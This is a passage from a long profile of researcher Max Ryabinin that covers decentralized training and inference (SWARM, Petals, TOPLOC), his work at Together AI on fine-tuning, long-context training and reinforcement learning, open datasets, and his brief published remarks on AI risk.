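In their abstract, Ryabinin and colleagues give the network speed as less than 200 megabits a second. But their measurements showed that keeping a T4 GPU fully used would take about 318 megabits a second for uploads and 398 for downloads, plus roughly 100 for averaging and other traffic. The lower speed was presumably enough for training, but not for full use of the GPUs. Many home connections couldn't upload at even 200 megabits a second.

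SWARM showed that unreliable machines with ordinary connections could train a model about 60 times the size of sahajBERT, but BLOOM was 174 times the size of that model. By the paper's estimates, the 400 T4s did about as much work as 39 A100s on a perfect network, a tenth of the number that trained BLOOM. As with Moshpit SGD, the machines were rented, so the experiment didn't test whether volunteers would supply them.

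### Petals: running BLOOM on other people's computers

Anyone could download BLOOM, but few people could run it because its parameters take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each, far more than any single GPU could hold. One workaround, offloading, keeps the model in a computer's ordinary memory and copies it to the GPU a layer at a time. The computer has to copy the entire model again for each token, which takes at least 5.5 seconds for BLOOM. Companies also offered access to large models over the internet, but researchers couldn't see or change what happened inside the models.

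*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) splits a model across volunteers' computers, which act as servers and each hold a few consecutive layers. A user's computer sends its request through a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. Petals is built on Hivemind and compresses activations with a method from SWARM. The servers store the parameters at 8 bits instead of 16, which cuts the number of 8-gigabyte GPUs needed for BLOOM from 44 to 22 with almost no effect on accuracy.

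When someone uses Petals to have BLOOM continue a sentence, the client measures the delay to nearby servers and looks for the fastest chain that covers the model's 70 layers. It converts the latest token into a vector of 14,336 numbers, using a table stored on the user's computer, and sends the vector to the first server, which might hold layers 1 to 10. That server runs its layers and the result goes to the server with layers 11 to 20, continuing through layer 70. The client then works out how likely each possible next token is, picks one and sends it through the chain to generate the token after it.

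At 8 bits per number, the vector takes only about a millisecond to send at 100 megabits a second, so delay matters much more than bandwidth. In a test with three servers, cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits a second reduced the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second, but adding 100 milliseconds of delay reduced it to 1.23.

Each server also stores some of its results for earlier tokens, because the model needs them to process later ones. If the server with layers 31 to 40 leaves after 200 tokens, its stored results are lost, but the client has kept a copy of everything it sent to that server. The client finds another server with the same layers and sends it those inputs, and the new server recalculates the lost results. The text can then continue from token 201. If too few servers are left with those layers, other servers switch to hosting them.

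Borzunov and colleagues compared the speed of Petals with the theoretical maximum for offloading. The first column of figures is for writing one text, and the second is for processing 64 texts at once, as in fine-tuning.

| Setup | One text (tokens per second) | 64 texts (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Petals, three A100 servers, fast network | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Petals, 12 simulated weaker servers, slow network | 0.57 | 44.3 |
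| Petals, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading, one A100 | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading, three A100s | 0.09 | 325.1 |

The 14 real servers belonged to individuals and university laboratories. They produced a token every 1.2 seconds, more than four times as fast as offloading. This was slow for a conversation but usable. A server with eight A100s generated about four tokens a second, so people with access to one had no reason to use Petals for speed. Petals also had little or no advantage for large batches, because offloading can copy a layer once and use it for many texts. Ryabinin also worked on that approach, as one of 14 authors on *High-throughput Generative Inference of Large Language Models with a Single GPU* (2023).

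In 2023 Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues presented a fuller version at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, compared local and distributed ways of running models with more than 50 billion parameters. By then Petals could also run Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and generated text up to ten times as fast as offloading, according to Yandex Research's *Distributed ML*.

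Users can also fine-tune a model through Petals. The client trains a small addition to the model and keeps it on the user's computer. The servers pass gradients back but never change their own layers, so many people can adapt the same model at once without interfering with one another.

### Privacy, cheating and free riders

The computers that hold a model's first layers can work out what the user typed. Borzunov and colleagues advised anyone with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network. This rules out the public version of Petals for, for example, medical records and most companies' internal documents. Methods for computing on hidden data might eventually help, but Petals didn't include any.

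A server could also return false results, either to mislead users or to avoid doing the work. Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers put down a deposit of points, which they would lose if someone caught them cheating. Points could also reward people for hosting layers, since Petals users didn't have to contribute anything in return. In the 2022 paper, both ideas were still proposals.

### Alexander Borzunov

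Borzunov was the contact author for Petals and is named first on both Petals papers. He had worked with Ryabinin since at least the sahajBERT run in 2021. Ryabinin's publication list marks him and Borzunov as equal contributors to Training Transformers Together, and Borzunov and Gorbunov as equal contributors to the paper on training with people who may cheat. Borzunov listed the same affiliations as Ryabinin, HSE University and Yandex, on SWARM and both Petals papers.

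### Checking strangers' work: TOPLOC

Ryabinin returned to the problem of false results as a co-author of *TOPLOC* (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and presents a way to check that a computer ran the model it was supposed to run. The 2021 method for catching cheats during training relied on exact fingerprints, which may not match when two computers do the same work on different GPUs, because the GPUs can round numbers slightly differently. TOPLOC uses a fingerprint that tolerates these small differences but still shows whether someone has swapped the model, altered the prompt or used less precise numbers. In the paper's tests, it caught every such change without a false alarm. The fingerprints take up only 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

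Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers in many places, used TOPLOC for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers and is then adjusted to make the successful ones more likely. Prime Intellect had no reason to trust the computers that generated the answers. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and the company could save more time by checking only a random sample. The computers' owners didn't know which answers it would check, and they received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Generating answers also suits scattered machines better than the tasks in DeDLOC or SWARM, since the machines don't need to exchange gradients while they do it. TOPLOC doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the computer that runs the model still has access to the text.

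### Getting the work published

In July 2025 Ryabinin wrote that getting a paper on decentralized deep learning into a top conference "can be quite tough", in a post reproduced on *Trendaavat aiheet*, a trending-topics page run by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. He explained that many reviewers don't know why anyone would want to train this way, and that the usual experiments don't include the problems the research is meant to solve. He was pleased that Prime Intellect and Pluralis, another company in the field, were making the effort to publish. He thought that just preparing a paper makes researchers more careful about their experiments.

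His first paper on the subject had met this kind of doubt. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) refused to raise the paper's score because nobody could know how a peer-to-peer system would perform until people used it. Another considered a working prototype a real contribution, and the conference accepted the paper. The first reviewer's objection was reasonable, since Ryabinin and Gusev had tested Learning@home on only a few GPUs and partly in simulation. But a group without funding can hardly recruit thousands of volunteers before it has published anything. To compare SWARM with established systems at all, Ryabinin and colleagues had to test it under conditions it wasn't designed for, which was the other difficulty he described.

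Between 2020 and 2023, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted at least six of Ryabinin's papers on decentralized training and inference. By 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations also had a workshop on the subject, Modular, Collaborative and Decentralized Deep Learning, where he gave a keynote.

### Wider access and harder oversight

Ryabinin and colleagues made much the same case for SWARM as Ryabinin and Gusev had made for crowdsourcing in 2020, adding that the cost of experiments holds back work on less widely used languages. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis goes further, arguing that training on scattered consumer hardware would challenge the few companies that provide the largest models and let the people who help train a model govern it.

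Decentralization would also make training harder to oversee. A government can inspect a data centre or require its owner to report a large training run. A run on thousands of privately owned computers in many countries has no single site to inspect, and there may be no one with the power to stop it. Pluralis itself expects decentralized training to significantly change model governance and AI safety research. So far this objection hardly applies to Ryabinin's own experiments. The organizers of sahajBERT approved each participant, and the 400 GPUs in the SWARM run came from a cloud provider that could have cut them off. The objection would matter much more if the same methods could train the most capable models on machines that nobody tracks.

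Le Scao and colleagues also see a danger in concentration. They argue that when a handful of mostly industrial institutions control the resources, the technology becomes harder to govern inclusively and reliably. BigScience was their alternative. It avoided part of the dilemma by giving hundreds of people a say in how to build BLOOM while training the model on one public machine that the French state could supervise. But this approach made the project depend on a government grant, and some of the people who worked on the engineering could not use the computer.

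## Work at Together AI since 2023

Together AI rents out clusters of Nvidia GPUs, a kind of hardware that Ryabinin tried to do without in his doctoral research. It also runs open-weight models for customers over the internet and sells tools for training and adapting them, according to the company's product summary.

Ryabinin probably joined Together AI between 2023 and late 2024. His 2023 papers on SWARM and Petals list HSE and Yandex as his affiliations. By 25 November 2024, he was the first of five authors on a Together AI blog post about fine-tuning, according to Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs. He had probably joined by then, but could have started soon after receiving his doctorate in July 2023.

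He had already worked with Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Chris Ré, three of the five founders on Together AI's staff list. They were among his co-authors on *FlexGen* (2023), the conference version of the paper on offloading large models. Neither his website nor his conference biography connects the paper with his move.

As a Distinguished Research Scientist, Ryabinin led the development of training infrastructure that several of the company's products use. He now leads the Model Shaping team. According to Together AI's job advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Large-Scale Learning*, the team builds services for choosing and improving open models and researches cheaper training. The company was recruiting in San Francisco, Amsterdam and London for someone who would publish at major conferences and then help engineers put the new methods into the product. It considered experience with decentralized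 training an advantage.

### The fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data for a particular use. A company might fine-tune a model to answer customers in its own style or handle questions about its industry's rules. Together AI's service provides the GPUs and training software, and the customer supplies the data.

The customer first chooses a model. In April 2025 the options included Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, according to Together AI's *Together Fine-Tuning Platform, Now With Preference Optimization and Continued Training* (2025). That September, Together AI (2025) let all customers use other models from Hugging Face's public collection, but warned that unusual ones might not work well. A later upgrade extended the service to models with up to a trillion parameters.

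Next the customer uploads examples, such as past conversations. Some of the replies may be poor, so the customer can give any message a weight of zero. The model still reads that message as part of the conversation but doesn't learn to imitate it.

In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to reproduce example replies. The service can also train it on pairs of replies to the same message, with one marked as better. This method, Direct Preference Optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. Suppose training has made the model twice as likely as the copy to write the better reply and half as likely to write the worse one. The ratio of those two changes is four, and further training raises it. Older methods first train a separate model to score replies, but Direct Preference Optimization skips this step. Ryabinin, Ivan Provilkov and Zain Hasan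 wrote the company's explainer, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

Customers can train every parameter or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small addition to the model, called an adapter, as fine-tuning through Petals does. At April 2025 prices, one pass over 10 million tokens with LoRA cost $4.80 for a model of up to 16 billion parameters and $29 for one of 70 to 100 billion. Preference training cost two and a half times as much. By Together AI's own measurements, better data preparation had made its large training runs up to 32% faster and ordinary ones up to 17% faster.

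Together AI sells an evaluation tool that customers can use to check whether the new model is any better. In February 2026 the company added comparisons between open models and leading commercial ones, according to Plushcap's *Together AI Blog*. If the result isn't good enough, or if users' habits change, the customer can continue training from the last version instead of starting again. Protege AI, an early customer that checks marketing material against regulations, used this to keep updating a separate model for each of its clients.

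Finally, the customer can run the model on Together AI's servers or download the weights and run it elsewhere. Ryabinin is one of ten authors on the April 2025 announcement, nine on the September upgrade post and eight on the February 2026 post, but the bylines don't show who built which part.

### Together Post-Training

On 19 October 2026, Together AI announced a service for customers who want to write their own training procedures. The service belongs to the Model Shaping part of the business, which Ryabinin heads, but his role doesn't show that he worked on it himself. Plushcap lists only the company as the author of the announcement.

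Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes how the customer's code and Together AI's GPUs share the work of reinforcement learning. In each step, the customer's program requests a batch of answers, the GPUs generate them, and the customer's code scores them. The GPUs then compute gradients from the scores, update the model and copy the new parameters to the machines that generate the next batch. The company charges for each minute that the GPUs are ready, not for each token.

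Some of these problems also came up in Ryabinin's earlier research. To save time, the service can generate new answers while it is still training on the last ones, but the new answers come from a model that is one step out of date. DeDLOC allowed a one-step delay for the same reason. The machines that generate answers may also round numbers differently from those that train the model. TOPLOC had to allow for such differences when checking strangers' work. In a mixture of experts, a small difference can send a token to a different expert, so on models that support it, the service records which experts processed each token and uses the same ones in training.

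Together AI tried the service on Lao, which the open model Qwen3.8-27B handled so badly that it answered in Thai. In the company's own test of its product, reported in *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, training the model to imitate a stronger one brought its Lao translation to 93% of the stronger model's score without harming its Thai.

### Untied Ulysses: training on very long texts

Some uses need a model that can take in a whole codebase or a very long document at once, but training one is difficult because the GPUs run out of memory. *Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a way to fit longer texts on the same machines. Ravi Ghadia is the first author, and he and Ryabinin are the paper's contacts.

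The difficulty comes from attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each one's value to use. Many separate units, called heads, do this in parallel. The memory needed for all these vectors grows in proportion to the length of the text.

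Ghadia and colleagues estimate that scoring the model's predictions needs 15 times as much memory as attention, because the model assigns a number to every entry in its vocabulary for every token. But each token is scored separately, so the calculation is easy to do a piece at a time. They used existing software for this and moved other stored results to the computer's ordinary memory, which left attention as the main obstacle.

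An existing method, DeepSpeed-Ulysses, divides the text among the GPUs, and each GPU computes the vectors for its own part. Attention needs the whole text, so the GPUs then exchange data until each has the vectors of every token for some of the heads. With two GPUs and four heads, one GPU gets heads 1 and 2, and the other gets heads 3 and 4. Each GPU needs enough memory to hold all the vectors for its heads at once, plus space for the exchange.

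The new method, UPipe, processes the heads in small groups. In the same example, the GPUs first process heads 1 and 2, taking one each. They then process heads 3 and 4, reusing the memory from the first two. The arithmetic is the same, but the GPUs need only half as much temporary memory.

For a text of *S* tokens, with *C* GPUs, *H* heads and *d* numbers in each vector, DeepSpeed-Ulysses needs up to 12 × *S* × *H* × *d* / *C* bytes of temporary space on each GPU. The factor of 12 comes from three vectors at two bytes per number, doubled by the exchange. UPipe replaces *H* with the number of heads in a group, which can be as small as *C*, or one head per GPU. Qwen3-32B has 64 heads, so on eight GPUs the temporary space falls to an eighth, which is the paper's headline saving of 87.5%. The total saving is smaller because the GPUs also store other data. For Llama3-8B at three million tokens,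 peak memory use fell by about 21%.

In Llama3-8B, 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. UPipe processes the query heads in four groups, sending all eight sets with the first group and reusing them for the other three. This halves the traffic compared with sending keys and values with every group.

The table shows training speed, in tokens per second per GPU, for Llama3-8B on eight H100s, which are data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. FPDT is an older method that saves GPU memory by repeatedly moving parts of the text to the computer's ordinary memory.

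| Length of text (tokens) | DeepSpeed-Ulysses | FPDT | UPipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 2,320 | 1,172 | 2,281 |
| 1 million | 475 | 382 | 473 |
| 3 million | 162 | 153 | 166 |
| 4 million | out of memory | 120 | 126 |
| 5 million | out of memory | failed | 98 |

UPipe was 2% slower than DeepSpeed-Ulysses on the shortest texts, because starting many small calculations takes extra time. With Qwen3-32B on 16 GPUs, it was 11% slower at that length. The difference almost disappeared on long texts, where each calculation is large enough to keep a GPU busy. With UPipe, 16 GPUs could train Llama3-8B on texts of eight million tokens, compared with six million using the usual combination of methods.

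Five million tokens on one eight-GPU server was a quarter more than FPDT could handle, but training at that length is still very slow. Each GPU processes 98 tokens a second, so one update to the model takes nearly two hours. Saving memory doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens, which grows with the square of the text's length. At three million tokens, these comparisons already took up 96% of the training time.

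UPipe also depends on the GPUs being close together. Ghadia and colleagues used links of 900 gigabytes a second within each server, tens of thousands of times as fast as the home connections that Ryabinin planned for in 2020. The method makes better use of a cluster but wouldn't help volunteers who don't have one.

### Learning from expert answers

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as it can for an arithmetic puzzle but not for a poem. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) proposed Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, which trains a model without such a program, using only questions and expert answers. The model acts as both writer and critic. The writer answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly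 and the writer for fooling it, with a partial reward for ties. On puzzles that ask for a way to make 24 from four numbers, a small model reached 54.4% accuracy, against 40.7% for ordinary training on the same answers and 57.7% for training with a program that checked them. On harder mathematics, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.5%, against 49.3% for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2% with one. A model of the same size beat the expert's poem 25.0% of the time, against 5.9% with ordinary training. But GPT-5 judged the poems, so this doesn't establish that human readers would prefer them. The critic also rewards answers for resembling an expert's, even though they may be wrong, and the mathematics results suggest that this lowers accuracy somewhat.

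### Reusing old training runs

Fine-tuning produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model or adapter, which people often use for one task and then forget. In *Mashup Learning*, Lo Cicero Vaina, Chumachenko and Ryabinin (2026) tested old checkpoints on a small sample of a new task (256 examples were enough), averaged the parameters of the best ones and started training from there. In the main tests, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. With a library of 1,000 public adapters, it rose by 5.1 points, to 78.5%. The new models reached the final accuracy of ordinary training in 41–46% fewer steps. That somewhat overstates the advantage, because ordinary training had usually come within 1% of its final accuracy well before the end. Including the time spent choosing and combining checkpoints, full fine-tuning took 19–37% less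 time on average and LoRA 12–14% less. In a few LoRA tests, choosing the checkpoints took more time than it saved.

A fine-tuning company accumulates thousands of checkpoints suitable for this method. But Together AI promises customers control over their data and models, so it could hardly mix one customer's checkpoint into another's without permission. The method is easier to use with checkpoints from a single company, or with the many that people have already published.

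### Open data

Ryabinin also co-wrote *RedPajama* (2024), which presents two public datasets for training language models. The first reproduces the training data of Meta's original Llama model, which Meta had described but not released. The second is a much larger collection of web pages, with quality measures that let researchers choose their own filters.

Anyone can download such a dataset, but its creators don't necessarily have the right to license the text in it. In June 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, brought together 30 people to discuss how to build datasets without this problem. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), by Baack, Biderman and colleagues, came out of that meeting. Ryabinin is one of its 39 authors, listed with 21 others in the last of three groups, "Contributors", so the views in it aren't his in particular.

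Baack and colleagues distinguish between datasets that others could rebuild from the documentation, datasets that others can also download, and datasets that others may also freely reuse and change. RedPajama's web pages meet the first two standards but not the third, because most web pages have no open licence.

The third standard is hard to reach even with material that ought to be free. Copyright law differs between countries. A web page may link to an open licence that covers only one photograph on it. About 480,000 books published in the United States between 1929 and 1989 are probably out of copyright because nobody renewed it, but nobody has a full list of them. Other books are certainly free to use but exist only on paper, or in scans that libraries or Google don't release in bulk. Volunteer projects often have no legal entity to take responsibility if someone sues.

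The paper recommends that dataset builders record each item's source and licence in a machine-readable form, publish their filtering code, respect requests not to use a work, and let people ask for their material to be removed later. Removing material conflicts with another of the paper's aims, letting researchers repeat an experiment on identical data. Baack and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. They ask governments to help identify out-of-copyright works, pay for some of the work, and give builders time to correct licensing mistakes before facing legal penalties.

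They also advise against relying heavily on automatic translation to cover more languages, because it is often poor and loses what is specific to a culture. Another paper from that year, with Ryabinin as one of eight authors, partly supports the opposite view. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated a large English collection into nine languages. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the result matched or beat others of similar size on understanding and reasoning in languages other than English, with about a tenth of the training data. This is good evidence that models can learn general skills from translated text, but the objection about culture still applies, since the documents were chosen from English web pages.

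### Remarks on AI risk

Ryabinin, Cai and Provilkov briefly discuss risk in the impact statement of *Escaping the Verifier*. They write that their method may make it easier to train stronger models for tasks without an automatic check, but that the risks are those of more capable language models in general and need no special emphasis. They recommend selecting data carefully, testing for safety before release and setting rules on use. Their discussion is much less specific than the list of harms Ryabinin and Gusev gave in 2020.

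Together AI takes a clearer position on openness, which it believes will produce the best outcomes for society. This is the company's view, not a personal statement by Ryabinin. Open weights also make one of the three researchers' recommendations harder to follow, because Together AI can enforce rules on the models it runs but has little control over a model once a customer has downloaded it.
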